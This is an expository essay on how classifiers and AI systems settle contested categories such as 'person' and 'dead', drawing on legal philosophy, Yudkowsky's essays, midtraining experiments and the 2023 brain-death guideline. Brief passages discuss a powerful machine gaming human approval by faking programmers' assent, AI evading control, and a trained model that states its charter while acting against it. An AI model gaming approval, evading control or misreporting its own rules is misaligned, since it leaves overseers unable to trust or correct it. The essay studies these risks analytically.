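# Defining "person" and "death" for machine classifiers

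## From a harm rule to a classifier's label

A harm rule forbids, limits or flags harm to people. A simple example is "Do not injure a person." Criminal codes and codes of medical ethics contain longer versions, and engineers now build such rules into cars, content filters and robots. Applying a harm rule requires knowing which things are persons and, in some cases, whether a person is still alive. The answer is nearly always obvious, but doctors, courts and religious traditions have disagreed about borderline cases for decades. A machine that acts on the rule will treat each of these cases one way or another, even while people still disagree.

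Suppose a hospital buys a robot that moves beds and equipment, and its developers give it that one rule. The robot comes near four things, and the word "person" alone does not determine which of them the rule covers. The first is a patient in intensive care with brain death. Doctors have determined death from the loss of brain function, while a ventilator keeps the body supplied with oxygen. The second is a patient in a vegetative state, who is awake at times but shows no observable sign of awareness. The third is the fetus of a pregnant woman walking past. The fourth is a life-size poster of a man.

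Developers write rules for robots in this form. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes robots that run on language and vision models. The model's prompt (the text it receives before it acts) begins with a "constitution" of safety rules in ordinary language. One generated constitution raised the paper's alignment score from 68.7% to 80.6%.

### The stages between rule and action

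A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as an image, a text or a brain recording, to a category, usually with a score. To build one from a rule, people usually define the rule's terms, write an annotation guideline based on the definition, and use the guideline to label examples. Engineers then train a model on the labeled examples. The model scores each new input, a threshold converts the score into a verdict, and the verdict triggers an action. At almost every stage, people make choices about what counts as a "person", and some of these choices are much easier to find afterwards than others.

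*Position* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) describes the earlier stages with a framework from the social sciences, where researchers have long measured things that nobody can observe directly, such as ideology and democracy. The framework starts with a background concept, which is everything people might mean by a word. Someone then narrows this to an explicit definition that connects the concept to observable things. The definition is the basis for instruments, including guidelines, classifiers and scoring rules, which produce the measurements.

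The drafter of a rule, perhaps a legislature or a company's safety team, usually uses the word "person" without defining it. Readers can't tell from the text whether the drafter would have wanted the word to include a fetus.

People should first argue seriously about the boundary when they write the definition. Wallach and colleagues give the example of measuring text that demeans social groups. Their imagined researchers first choose which groups to cover (women, people over 40, people with disabilities), then list patterns of language to count, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. Each choice leaves something out, and a colleague might object that the list omits common slurs. People with no technical training can still join this argument because it is about meanings. If nobody writes the definition down, researchers still make these choices later, when they build the measurement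 instruments, and Wallach and colleagues warn that outsiders can then engage with the choices only indirectly.

An annotation guideline is a set of written instructions that people or models follow to label training and test data. For the hospital robot, it might be the single line "Draw a box around every person." An annotator labeling a photograph of the corridor then has to decide whether the person on the poster counts, which the line doesn't specify. The guideline's author either settles such cases or leaves them to the annotator without noticing. Research groups often publish their guidelines, but companies often keep theirs private.

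The label may also depend on who assigns it. Wallach and colleagues consider having demeaning text labelled by sociolinguists, members of the groups concerned, or crowdworkers, who are probably the cheapest. A neurologist, a patient's sister and a crowdworker might well label a brain-dead patient differently. Unless the project keeps the individual votes, later readers can't tell a three-to-two split among five annotators from a unanimous label.

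In training, engineers adjust a model's internal numbers until its outputs match the labels closely enough. The boundary between "person" and "not a person" is then encoded in millions or billions of numbers. No one can read it from them, so the practical way to find it is to run test cases. The model gives each new input a score, such as 0.62 for "person". Engineers choose the threshold, the score at which the system treats the input as a person, and designers choose what follows, such as whether the robot stops, slows down or calls a nurse. They can also let the system abstain, which means it gives no verdict and passes the case to a human or to a safer default. Anyone with access to the code can see the threshold, but they can't tell from a figure such as 0.5 what anyone thought about brain death.

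A robot that takes its rule from a prompt skips the middle of this sequence. Its developers may not define "person" or write a guideline for it. In that case, the underlying model's general training determines what counts as a person, and the only part anyone can inspect is the sentence that contains the undefined word.

### Ambiguity, vagueness and dispute

Words can be unclear in several ways, and the remedies differ. Durant's *Seeing sense* distinguishes polysemy (one word with several meanings), vagueness and contestability in the core vocabulary of law, and these distinctions also apply to "person".

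Ambiguity is the easiest problem to fix. A word is ambiguous when it has more than one meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* gives the example of "child", which can mean offspring of any age or only young offspring. The speaker only has to state which meaning applies. "Person" is ambiguous in this way. In many legal texts it covers companies, and people looking at a photograph will readily count a man on a poster as one of the people in it, though no one believes the poster can be injured. One more sentence in the guideline is enough to specify the intended meaning.

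A word is vague when it has borderline cases, where it is unclear whether the word applies even when the relevant facts are known. "Child", in the sense of a young human, is vague. A one-day-old is a child, and one more day never seems to turn a child into a non-child, but repeating that step 36,500 times leads to the conclusion that a centenarian is a child. Logicians call this the sorites paradox, and rejecting the second premise to escape it seems to require a last day of childhood. Someone who declares that "child" means anyone under eighteen has made a new, sharper term for a special purpose, and the ordinary word is still vague. The encyclopedia recommends judging such a term by its simplicity, its fruitfulness and how much ordinary usage it preserves. An operational definition, which gives observable tests so that different people reach the same answer, also creates a new term wherever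 it settles borderline cases.

The same entry lists the question of when a fertilized egg becomes a person among those that no inquiry could answer. This is disputed, since people who hold that a person exists from fertilization see no unclear zone. The entry also reports a general warning from the philosopher Israel Scheffler against giving up on a question by declaring it indeterminate. For example, anatomists can find where a snake's tail begins by following the rib cage down, even though the question sounds unanswerable.

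In the best-known example of vagueness in a rule, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart (1958), in *Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals*, imagines a rule against taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers a car, but it is less clear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy cars or aeroplanes. Hart argues that a general word needs a core of settled meaning, or nobody could communicate with it, and that a "penumbra" of debatable cases surrounds the core. In the penumbra "the classifier", who for Hart is a judge, "must make a decision which is not dictated to him". Hart adds that logic alone cannot decide such cases, since facts do not come with legal labels attached, and that someone has to take responsibility for the decision.

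Lon Fuller replied that even the core is less settled than it looks. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Fuller's example of a group of patriots who want to mount a military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep it out. Schauer summarizes Fuller as holding that the language of a rule could never settle a legal outcome by itself. A surgeon's incision raises much the same difficulty for "do not injure".

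The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* describes a real case close to Hart's, *Garner v Burr*, decided in England in 1951. An Act made it an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on a chicken coop and towed it behind a tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because a chicken coop is not a vehicle. The appeal court reversed the decision because the regulations were there partly to protect road surfaces, and iron wheels damage a road whatever they carry. There was also a respectable principle in favour of acquittal, that a criminal law should apply only to what it unequivocally forbids.

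The appeal court could reason this way because nobody disputed that the regulations were meant to protect roads. The same reasoning works for the poster, because a rule against injuring people isn't meant to protect paper. It is harder to apply to the brain-dead patient, because people disagree about what the rule is meant to protect. Some would say it protects a living human organism, while others would say it protects a being that is aware or could become aware again.

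The standard reference for this sort of disagreement is Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). Someone may dispute the statement "This picture is painted in oils" because he thinks the paint is tempera. Both sides know what "painted in oils" means, and examining the paint would settle the matter. But someone can accept every fact about a picture and still dispute the statement "This picture is a work of art". Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use inevitably involves endless disputes about its proper use. He held that argument cannot resolve such disputes, but that they can be "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence".

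Gallie's conditions are fairly strict. People must use the concept to credit a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts, which people can rank differently without contradicting themselves, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must know that others use the word differently and defend its own use against theirs. Democracy is one of Gallie's examples. One party stresses the majority's power to choose and remove governments, another every citizen's equal chance to reach office, and a third continuous participation in political life. Two further conditions are meant to rule out cases where people are merely talking past each other. All sides must trace their use to an example whose authority they accept, and their competition must plausibly sustain or improve the original achievement.

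"Person" fits Gallie's list badly, because being a person is not usually considered an achievement. Väyrynen, in *Essential Contestability and Evaluation*, notes that writers have called personhood essentially contested anyway, and offers an account that makes better sense of the practice. A concept can have the middle features on the list without praising anything, so long as it has several dimensions and no fixed weights. "Painful" is the main example. Whether a day with hours of mild pain was more painful than a day with short bursts of severe pain depends on how much weight duration gets relative to intensity. Biologists' disputes over what counts as a species have a similar structure. "Person" plausibly does too, with dimensions such as a living human body, present awareness, and the capacity to gain or regain awareness. Two people at a bedside can agree on every reading and still weigh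 these dimensions differently. Väyrynen also contrasts such disputes with vagueness, because some of them may reach the core of a concept and not only its edges.

A looser definition than Gallie's is enough for classifiers. A category is contested if informed people dispute its boundary because they disagree about values or purposes, and not only about facts. The dispute doesn't have to be endless. Väyrynen points out that people often agree on a weighting for the purpose at hand, as hospital staff might if painkillers ran short and they had to decide whom to treat first. This is encouraging for developers, who need a workable line for one use rather than a complete theory of persons, but the agreement holds only for that use. Wallach and colleagues similarly point out that an instrument valid in one context may not be valid in another. A "person" label from street photographs therefore needs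 fresh scrutiny before anyone relies on it in a hospital.

### Rules and standards

Lawyers distinguish rules, in the narrow sense, from standards. A speed limit is a rule because a number decides nearly every case. A ban on careless driving is a standard. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, legislators use a standard here because careless driving takes too many forms for any one measurable criterion. They can turn part of it into a rule, for instance by setting the tread depth at which a tyre counts as bald. The drafters of a rule decide cases in advance, and the rule will catch some that they would have let go. A standard leaves the decision to a judge, so a driver in a borderline case may learn only afterwards whether he broke the law. "Do not injure a person" is as short as a rule but works like a standard in borderline cases. A classifier with a fixed threshold turns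 it into a rule like a speed limit, whether or not anyone intended that.

### Factual and definitional uncertainty

The robot's camera registers a man-sized shape at the end of a dim corridor, but the image is too poor to show whether it is a visitor or the poster. This is factual uncertainty, which means not yet knowing what the case is like. A laser rangefinder, which measures depth, would resolve it by showing whether the shape is flat. With the brain-dead patient, the doctors have done their tests and agree on all the results. The uncertainty is definitional, which means knowing what the case is like but not whether the category should include it. A better scanner would not resolve this, because no one disputes the facts it would measure.

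Measurement science has a parallel term, definitional uncertainty. JCGM, the international committee that maintains the vocabulary of metrology, defines it as the part of measurement uncertainty that comes from the finite detail in the definition of the thing measured, and treats it as the practical minimum for any measurement of that thing. For example, people are roughly a centimetre taller in the morning than at night, so an instrument accurate to a hundredth of a millimetre cannot determine a person's height to that accuracy unless the definition specifies a time of day. A more detailed definition lowers this minimum. For a contested category, more detail will make instruments agree with one another, but people who wanted a different definition may still object.

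The two kinds of uncertainty are not always easy to tell apart in advance. The encyclopedia's entry on vagueness describes murder inquiries that stalled because the suspect had an identical twin. Some of these cases became decidable when detectives learned that identical twins have different fingerprints, so the uncertainty in them had been factual. New instruments can also reveal facts that people then want a definition to take into account, as brain recordings from patients in a vegetative state have done. A score of 0.62 does not by itself show which kind of uncertainty is present, because it can come from a blurred photograph or from a clear photograph of something the annotators labelled inconsistently.

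### Errors, precision and ground truth

A false positive is a case the classifier wrongly puts in the category, such as a coat stand marked as a person. A false negative is a case it wrongly leaves out. For the robot, a false positive usually means a needless stop, and a false negative may mean a collision. Precision is the share of the classifier's positive labels that are correct. To measure any of these, testers need a set of answers to check against, which engineers call the ground truth.

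The ground truth is a set of labels that people or models produced under some guideline, and the choice of guideline can change a detector's measured precision. In an invented example, a test set of corridor photographs contains 200 people and 20 life-size posters of people. A detector marks 210 shapes as persons: 190 of the people, 15 of the posters and 5 coat stands. If the guideline excludes posters, the detector has 20 false positives and 10 false negatives, and its precision is 190 out of 210, or about 90%. If the guideline includes every human figure, the same output has 5 false positives and 15 false negatives, and precision rises to 205 out of 210, or about 98%.

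The better guideline for the robot is easy to identify because everyone agrees that posters do not need protection. Wallach and colleagues point out that abstract concepts have no directly observable, universally agreed labels, and that labels can be widely used without anyone having validated them. A tester has to adopt one side's labels before scoring a classifier on whether brain-dead patients count as persons.

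## Why examples alone do not settle the boundary

Given enough labeled examples, a learning program can learn to recognize cats and bicycles well without a written definition. Developers might hope to handle "person" and "dead" the same way. In August 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted two short essays arguing that this method fails for categories whose boundaries depend on what people care about. One is about poisons and a patient named Terri Schiavo. The other, *Magical Categories*, is about machines that learn to recognize smiles.

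### Two poisons

Nobody could tell just by looking that hemlock and cyanide are poisons and carrots are not. The difference is what happens to a person who swallows them. A substance is a fatal poison if giving it to someone puts that person into a state we classify as dead, so the boundary of "fatal poison" depends on the boundary of "dead". A simple experiment can still identify fatal poisons, as long as everyone can tell the dead from the living.

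Yudkowsky then imagines two poisons. The first destroys one kidney, which is dangerous but not fatal, because a person can live with the other. The second destroys nearly all the neurons in the brain and spares only enough of the brainstem to keep the body breathing while a hospital supplies nutrition. Yudkowsky expects readers to call only the second poison fatal, although both destroy an organ and leave a breathing body. A physiologist could predict every later blood test without deciding whether either patient had died. Yudkowsky argues that we call only the brain poison fatal because we care much more about the brain than about a kidney, and that the word then helps us choose which poison to take if we have to take one.

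The kidney patient will talk again and the brain patient won't. Any observer would want to predict such a large difference, but predicting it doesn't tell us whether to call it death or very severe disability. The answer Yudkowsky treats as obvious is not the usual legal one. The brain patient still breathes unaided, so doctors applying the standard tests for brain death would record a living patient. This arguably helps the argument, because the uncertainty is about how to define death, not about the patient's condition.

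Terri Schiavo was a real patient in a vegetative state, whose husband and parents fought in court over her feeding tube. In Yudkowsky's essay, a poison leaves her with a cerebral cortex that is mostly fluid and a body that still breathes. Yudkowsky says that if someone had removed and burned her brain while keeping her body alive, we would have to conclude that the person had died. People who hold that any living human organism is a person would reject even that conclusion. Yudkowsky gives no verdict on the case where the brain is badly damaged but still there. He argues that no experiment can settle the question until people agree on which facts matter. A DNA test would show that Schiavo was human, and a math problem would show that she couldn't solve it. Citing either result as proof that she was or wasn't a person assumes the moral premise that makes the result relevant.

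Yudkowsky calls a category "unnatural" when its boundary depends sensitively on the values of whoever draws it. He does not mean the term as a criticism. He thinks the purpose of moral argument is to draw and redraw such boundaries.

### What the labels leave out

The last premise is that training labels carry information only about the considerations that influenced the labelers. *Magical Categories* imagines training a program on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece. Nobody there was on life support, so the labelers would not have to consider whether a breathing body with a ruined brain is alive. The program would learn nothing about the Schiavo case, however many such pictures it was trained on.

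The essay also gives a more general counting argument. A 256-by-256 black-and-white image has 65,536 pixels, so there are N = 2^65,536 possible images and 2^N ways to sort them all into "in the category" and "out of it". Each labeled image eliminates half of the remaining ways. After k labels, 2^(N−k) are left, and exactly half of those put any given unseen image in the category. The learner's inductive bias, its built-in preference for some rules over others (such as simpler ones), decides how it classifies the unseen image.

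The counting argument alone proves too much, because it applies equally to cats, and classifiers recognize new cats very well. Their biases lead them to roughly the category people have in mind, but this works only if that category already covers the new case. The Greek pictures are the better argument because they show how a new case can raise a question that the labelers had never answered.

Yudkowsky was criticizing a 2001 proposal by Bill Hibbard, who wanted machines to learn to recognize happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and more powerful machines to use the result as their basic values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiley faces. Hibbard replied that a superintelligent machine would hardly miss a distinction that people make easily. In *Magical Categories* Yudkowsky answers that a smiley is easy to tell from a face, but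 that photographs of smiles and frowns don't determine whether the difference matters. Someone sorting artworks would say that the Mona Lisa is smiling, though she is only paint. The same question arises about "person" with the poster in the hospital corridor.

### Rules that agree on every training case

The problem can arise without exotic technology. In an invented example, a hospital trains a program on 1,000 patient records from before it had ventilators. Each record states whether the patient's heart was beating, whether the brain was working, and whether the doctors considered the patient alive.

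| Case | Heart beating | Brain working | Doctors' label | Heartbeat rule | Brain rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 patients on the wards | Yes | Yes | Alive | Alive | Alive |
| 500 bodies in the mortuary | No | No | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| New patient on a ventilator | Yes | No | None | Alive | Dead |

Both rules match all 1,000 labels but disagree about the new patient. The hospital could separate them by adding an uncontroversial case. During some heart operations, surgeons stop the heart while a pump circulates the blood, and everyone agrees that the patient is alive. Adding this patient to the records eliminates the heartbeat rule. But a third rule, that a patient is alive if either the heart or the brain is working, still fits every label, and it classifies the ventilator patient as alive.

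A learner that prefers short rules would now settle on the brain rule, but that result depends on how the hospital kept its records. If the column had been "blood circulating" instead of "heart beating", the surgical patient would have had a "yes" in both columns, and a circulation rule would have fitted just as well as the brain rule. The choice of column heading could therefore change which patients the learner classifies as dead.

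Testing on records held back from training wouldn't reveal the problem if those records came from the same wards. *Magical Categories* illustrates this with a story about a US Army classifier trained to find camouflaged tanks in photographs. It labeled all 100 held-back photographs correctly, then did no better than chance in the Pentagon's tests. The photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the classifier had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. Yudkowsky never found an original source and says the story may not be true.

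Experiments with language models provide firmer evidence. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) invented a shipping world in which a model assigns crews to trading runs. One rule is to choose the cheapest crew, and the other is a charter that shares out work by qualifications and past assignments and never mentions cost. They trained some copies of a model on documents about dispatchers who follow the charter and others on documents about dispatchers who maximize profit. All the copies then learned from the same 8,192 examples, in which both rules led to the same choice. When the rules later conflicted, the copies trained on charter documents followed the charter 90% of the time, and those trained on profit documents chose the cheapest crew 92% of the time.

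Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) got a similar result with cheese preferences in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They trained two models on identical conversations that favored, for instance, cream cheese over Brie. Before that, they had trained one model on documents that explained these preferences by affordability, and the other on documents that explained them by American values. The first model then preferred cheaper art and transport, while the second took more pro-American political positions. In both experiments the examples fit two rules, and earlier training determined which one the model used.

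The examples became decisive when they included conflicts. Baines and colleagues replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples, or 2%, with cases where the rules conflicted and the answer went against the model's earlier documents. Charter-following fell from 90% to 13% in the charter model, and profit-seeking fell from 92% to 46% in the profit model. The researchers mostly ran each condition once, in a fairly simple setting, so the exact figures may not carry over to other systems. Still, the results suggest that a few labels on disputed cases can matter more than thousands on undisputed ones, and someone has to decide what those labels should be.

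### Paperclips

Yudkowsky's paperclip example adds a machine that acts on the category it has learned. Trainers show an AI many paperclips, along with near misses such as staples, until it sorts new objects as they would. They then give it the goal of making paperclips. As the AI becomes more powerful, it finds that it could make paperclip shapes out of a few molecules each. The trainers would have rejected these shapes, but they never thought to include any in the training examples.

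People normally decide whether something counts as a paperclip by checking whether it holds papers together. That test works because they want paperclips for that purpose. If someone values paperclips for their own sake, no test of usefulness can show whether a molecular paperclip counts. "Person" is closer to the second case, since most people don't value persons for some further use.

The example overstates the problem for a hospital robot, which won't create new kinds of patient. But other technology does create new cases. Yudkowsky notes that in earlier times Schiavo would have stopped breathing long before anyone had to argue about her.

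### Whether the world draws the boundary

Zack Davis argues in *Where to Draw the Boundaries?* (2019) that categories should follow the structure of the world. An imagined opponent says that ancient sailors were free to count dolphins as fish, since a list of animals can't be wrong. Davis replies that words help people make predictions, and that some groupings allow better predictions than others.

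Davis later illustrated this with a number drawn at random from 1 to 8. The best guess is 4.5, with an expected squared error of 5.25. Learning whether the number is odd or even reduces the error only to 5, while learning whether it is above or below 4.5 reduces it to 1.25. Both hints eliminate half the possibilities, but only the second groups similar numbers together. Davis concludes that people who redraw a category for reasons unrelated to prediction are usually misleading someone, perhaps themselves. A hospital that redefined "dead" to improve its survival figures would be an example.

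This is a good objection to the idea that any boundary is as good as any other, but Yudkowsky's argument doesn't depend on that idea. Davis's measure works only after someone has chosen what to predict, and Davis accepts that this choice depends on values. Chocolate contains theobromine, which is harmless to people in ordinary amounts but can kill a dog, so whether chocolate counts as a poison depends on whose health we want to protect. The ventilator patient can likewise be grouped in two ways, both of which follow real structure in the world. The patient belongs with the living if we want to predict whether a body will stay warm and digest food, and with the dead if we want to predict whether someone will ever wake or speak.

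Some philosophers think the world does even less to settle where a concept's boundaries lie. The University of Leeds' *Kind concepts as idealised models* holds that people always have to choose the boundaries of kind concepts, even for lithium, although the facts and people's aims make some choices sillier than others.

### Clear cases and people to ask

Most of the people a robot meets are clearly alive and clearly persons, so worrying about the rest may seem excessive. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at the AI company Anthropic, develops a careful version of this objection in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026). He argues that a concept has to withstand only the pressure that a particular system will put on it. For example, an AI that uses honesty to regulate its behavior, without trying to be as honest as possible, is less likely to end up in strange situations. Borderline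 cases also often matter less than central ones. Someone who values life needn't care much whether a self-copying pattern in a computer simulation is alive, because the features that make it a doubtful case also make it less valuable.

That seems right for the computer pattern but much less convincing for Schiavo, whose family cared intensely about the answer. Carlsmith's main concern is whether philosophical mistakes could lead to permanent catastrophe, but the essay accepts that lesser mistakes can be quite harmful, and a harm rule has to deal with those as well. Disputed cases are also easy to overlook because they are rare. If 50 of 100,000 patients are in dispute, two classifiers that are right about all the others can give opposite verdicts on those 50 and still each score at least 99.95%, whichever side's labels the tester uses.

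The machine could also ask a person. Yudkowsky anticipated this suggestion and replied that "ask", "me" and "say yes" would then be the categories with unclear boundaries. *Magical Categories* raises the same objection to Hibbard's 2004 revision of the smile proposal, in which human expressions of agreement would help define happiness. A powerful enough machine might mass-produce things that resembled programmers saying yes. This objection has force against a machine that tries to collect as many approvals as possible, but little against a robot that stops and calls a nurse. Carlsmith points out that an AI that is unsure and not trying to evade control can often just ask.

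Asking still leaves the developers to decide whose answer counts when the neurologist and the patient's sister disagree. The robot could instead treat every doubtful case as a person, a cautious policy that Yudkowsky regards as a legitimate option. This policy has little downside for a robot that moves beds, and it lets the developers decide how the robot should act without deciding whether the patient is alive.

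### Models that know about the dispute

Language models have made one part of the 2008 argument out of date. The Greek pictures contained nothing about life support, but modern training text covers ventilators, the Schiavo case and decades of argument about both. Matthew Barnett made the broader case in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), using GPT-4, then a leading model. Barnett distinguished between an AI that understands human values, one that people can query for verdicts, and one that cares about those values. Barnett argued that GPT-4's verdicts were already nearly as good as an average person's. Carlsmith adds in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* (2025) that models learn concepts such as honesty early in training, which makes these concepts more likely to shape their motives.

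In a note added in May 2024 to an earlier essay, *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Yudkowsky writes that the original argument concerned how the complexity of human values affects what it takes to make an AI want the right things, not whether an AI could understand those values. A superintelligence, he writes, would have no trouble predicting them. In the essay, a device grants a wish to get someone's mother out of a burning building by blowing the building up. Current language models can easily predict that nobody wants this.

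Nearly everyone agrees about the mother, so a model that matches human judgment gets her case right. At a contested boundary, there is no single human judgment to match. Suppose 60% of a country's people consider the ventilator patient dead and 40% consider the patient alive. A model could learn those figures exactly and explain each side's reasons better than most of the people who hold them, but its developers would still have to choose whether it should follow the majority, the law, the family or the more cautious view. Carlsmith makes the related point that there may be no objectively correct way to extend a concept to a new case, and that different people might extend it differently even after careful reflection.

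If the developers leave the question open, the verdict may depend on which model they use. Anthropic found that models resolved conflicts between principles differently when their written specifications gave no clear guidance. A model's description of a rule is also a poor predictor of its behavior. Baines and colleagues found that after the 2% of conflicting examples had turned the charter model toward profit, it still recited the charter and said it preferred following rules to making money about as often as before.

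Training a model on documents that state the chosen verdict helps only partly. In a further experiment, Baines and colleagues left two of the charter's seven clauses out of the practice examples, so that only the documents covered them. The larger of two models followed those clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a copy trained without the documents. For the smaller model, the figures were 37% and 26%. Both models learned the five practiced clauses fully, with or without the documents. Developers who want a particular verdict on ventilator patients should therefore include such patients in the training examples, which means first agreeing on a label for them.

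## Death by brain criteria

Before hospitals had ventilators, a patient whose brain failed stopped breathing, and the heart stopped a few minutes later for lack of oxygen. Doctors had no reason to ask which failure was the death. Ventilators came into wide use in the 1950s and could push air into the lungs of a patient who had lost all drive to breathe, so the heart would go on beating. *Ancillary tests for brain death* recounts that French neurologists described such patients in 1959 and called their condition *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma.

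In August 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare a patient dead if the patient was unresponsive, had no movement, breathing or reflexes, and was still in that state a day later. The committee also recommended an EEG, a recording of the brain's electrical activity, though its chairman later said the members did not feel strongly about it. Its first reason for a new definition was that ventilated patients with no prospect of recovery were a burden on families and hospitals. Its second, which critics still point to, was that the old definition caused controversy when surgeons wanted organs for transplants.

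The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the American states, wrote the Uniform Determination of Death Act (UDDA) in 1980 to keep state laws consistent. Under the act, as quoted in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (Bernat, 2023), a person is dead after either "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". Doctors must decide "in accordance with accepted medical standards", which the act does not define. A presidential commission on medical ethics, which had helped draft the act, published the reasoning in its 1981 report *Defining Death*. The commission wanted a single standard for all legal purposes, because calling someone dead for one purpose and alive for another would cause confusion. Most states adopted the act with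 few or no changes. *Addressing the Problem of Brain Death Misdiagnosis* (Fitzsimmons, Drabiak and Shetty, 2025) cites an estimate that about 2% of hospital deaths are deaths by brain criteria.

### Concept, criterion and test

People argue about brain death at three levels. The concept is what death is, for example the end of the organism as a whole. The criterion is the bodily condition that shows the concept applies, such as the loss of all brain functions. The tests are what a doctor does to check for that condition, such as shining a light into the patient's eyes. Wallach and colleagues' sequence from background concept to definition to instruments has much the same structure. Critics of brain death argue that the criterion doesn't match the concept and that the tests don't match the criterion.

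In 1981 Bernat, a neurologist who defends brain death, and two colleagues objected that the UDDA confused these levels. In their view, death has one criterion, the loss of all brain functions, and two ways to test for it. If no machine supports the patient's breathing, a doctor can check that circulation and breathing have stopped, since a brain without blood soon stops working. If a ventilator is running, doctors need separate brain tests. Canada's Law Reform Commission proposed a statute of this kind in the same year, but only Manitoba adopted it. The American drafters kept two criteria to reassure doctors that they could still declare most deaths as before.

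### Whole brain, brainstem and higher brain

The UDDA uses the whole-brain criterion, under which every function of the brain must have stopped. The United Kingdom uses a brainstem criterion, largely through the influence of the neurologist Christopher Pallis. The brainstem, which connects the brain to the spinal cord, drives breathing, keeps the rest of the brain awake, and carries nearly all signals between the brain and the body. The higher-brain criterion requires only the permanent loss of consciousness and thought.

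A hypothetical patient has a large bleed in his brainstem. He is in a deep coma, has no brainstem reflexes and makes no effort to breathe, but the upper part of his brain still has a blood supply and some function. He is dead under the brainstem criterion but alive under the whole-brain criterion. He is dead under the higher-brain criterion if he can never be conscious again, which is probably the case, though no bedside test establishes it directly. If swelling then cuts off the blood to his whole brain, he is dead under all three criteria.

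Such patients are rare, and Bernat reports that the whole-brain and brainstem criteria give nearly identical results in practice. The higher-brain criterion would change the status of many more people, because it would count patients in a long-standing vegetative state as dead. These patients breathe unaided, and doctors and courts everywhere treat them as alive. Yudkowsky's verdict on the brain poison, which leaves a breathing body, in effect applies the higher-brain criterion. Medical societies and lawmakers have consistently rejected this criterion, but many doctors seem to find it persuasive. In *A survey of American neurologists about brain death* (2012), the most common justification neurologists gave for brain death was that a person who has irreversibly lost consciousness is dead, which is a higher-brain justification.

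### The 2023 guideline, step by step

Four American medical societies, including the American Academy of Neurology, published a joint guideline on brain death in adults and children in October 2023. Guideline Central's *Pediatric and Adult Brain Death/Death by Neurologic Criteria* (2023) lists its recommendations. According to The Hospitalist, a panel of 20 experts settled all 85 recommendations by anonymous voting because there was little high-quality evidence. The level of agreement determined whether doctors "must", "should" or "may" follow each one.

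Doctors first rule out conditions that can imitate brain death. They must know what injured the brain, and a scan should show damage severe enough to explain the patient's state. If the bleed or injury began near the brainstem, the scan should show catastrophic damage to the upper brain as well, so doctors would not start the evaluation on the man in the example until his condition got worse. They must also wait long enough to exclude recovery. The minimum is 24 hours after an injury from lack of oxygen, or 48 hours after any acute brain injury in children under two. The checklist from the American Academy of Neurology (2023) has boxes for the remaining conditions:

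- The patient's core temperature must be at least 36°C. A patient who has been at 35.5°C or below should first spend 24 hours at normal temperature.
- An adult's systolic blood pressure must be at least 100 mm Hg.
- Sedatives must no longer be affecting the brain. If doctors can't measure the level of a drug, they wait at least five half-lives.
- Blood alcohol must be no higher than 80 mg/dL, which is also the legal limit for driving in most states.
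- The patient must have no severe disturbance of blood chemistry. The suggested limits for sodium, for example, are 130 and 160 mmol/L.

The American Academy of Neurology's *2023 Brain Death Guideline* describes the chemistry limits as "practical thresholds based on consensus only". Doctors should not evaluate premature babies for brain death until 37 weeks after the start of the pregnancy.

The doctor next examines the patient for responses that come from the brain, any one of which rules out brain death. The patient must be in a coma, with no response to sight, sound or touch. The doctor applies painful stimuli to the head, trunk and limbs and watches for movement. An arm or leg may still jerk, because some reflexes run only through the spinal cord, and doctors should warn the family about this. The doctor then tests the brainstem reflexes. The pupils must not react to bright light. The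 eyes must not move when the doctor turns the patient's head or runs cold water into the ears. The patient must not blink when something touches the cornea, and must not gag or cough. Babies under six months must also show no sucking or rooting reflex.

The last step is the apnea test, which checks for any drive to breathe. When a person stops breathing, carbon dioxide builds up in the blood, and a working brainstem responds by triggering a breath. Doctors give pure oxygen for at least ten minutes and confirm that the carbon dioxide pressure in the arteries is normal, between 35 and 45 mm Hg. They then stop the ventilator's breaths while still supplying oxygen, and take a blood sample after 8 to 10 minutes. The result supports brain death if the patient has taken no breath, the blood's pH is below 7.30, and the carbon dioxide pressure has both reached 60 mm Hg and risen by at least 20 mm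 Hg from its starting level. If the patient takes a single breath, doctors stop the test and the patient is legally alive. They also stop it if blood pressure drops too low or oxygen saturation falls below 85%.

Countries have set different thresholds for this test. *Guidelines for the assessment and acceptance of potential brain-dead organ donors*, a Brazilian document from 2016, gives minimum carbon dioxide levels of 60 mm Hg in the United States, 55 in Brazil and 50 in Britain. A patient who reached 52 without breathing would have met only the British minimum. In the United States, the official time of death is when the laboratory reports the final blood result, even if nothing in the patient's body changes at that moment.

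If facial injuries make part of the examination impossible, or a patient is too unstable for the apnea test, doctors do as much of the evaluation as they can and add an ancillary test, which shows whether blood is reaching the brain. They can inject dye into the arteries and take X-rays, scan for a radioactive tracer or, in adults only, use Doppler ultrasound. The 2023 panel advised against using an EEG, which the Harvard committee had recommended in 1968. Doctors may not use an ancillary test to overrule a sign of brain activity, or to get around low body temperature or heavy sedation.

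An adult needs one examination and one apnea test. A second examination is optional, and this is the only recommendation at the "may" level. A child needs two examinations by different clinicians, at least 12 hours apart, with an apnea test after each.

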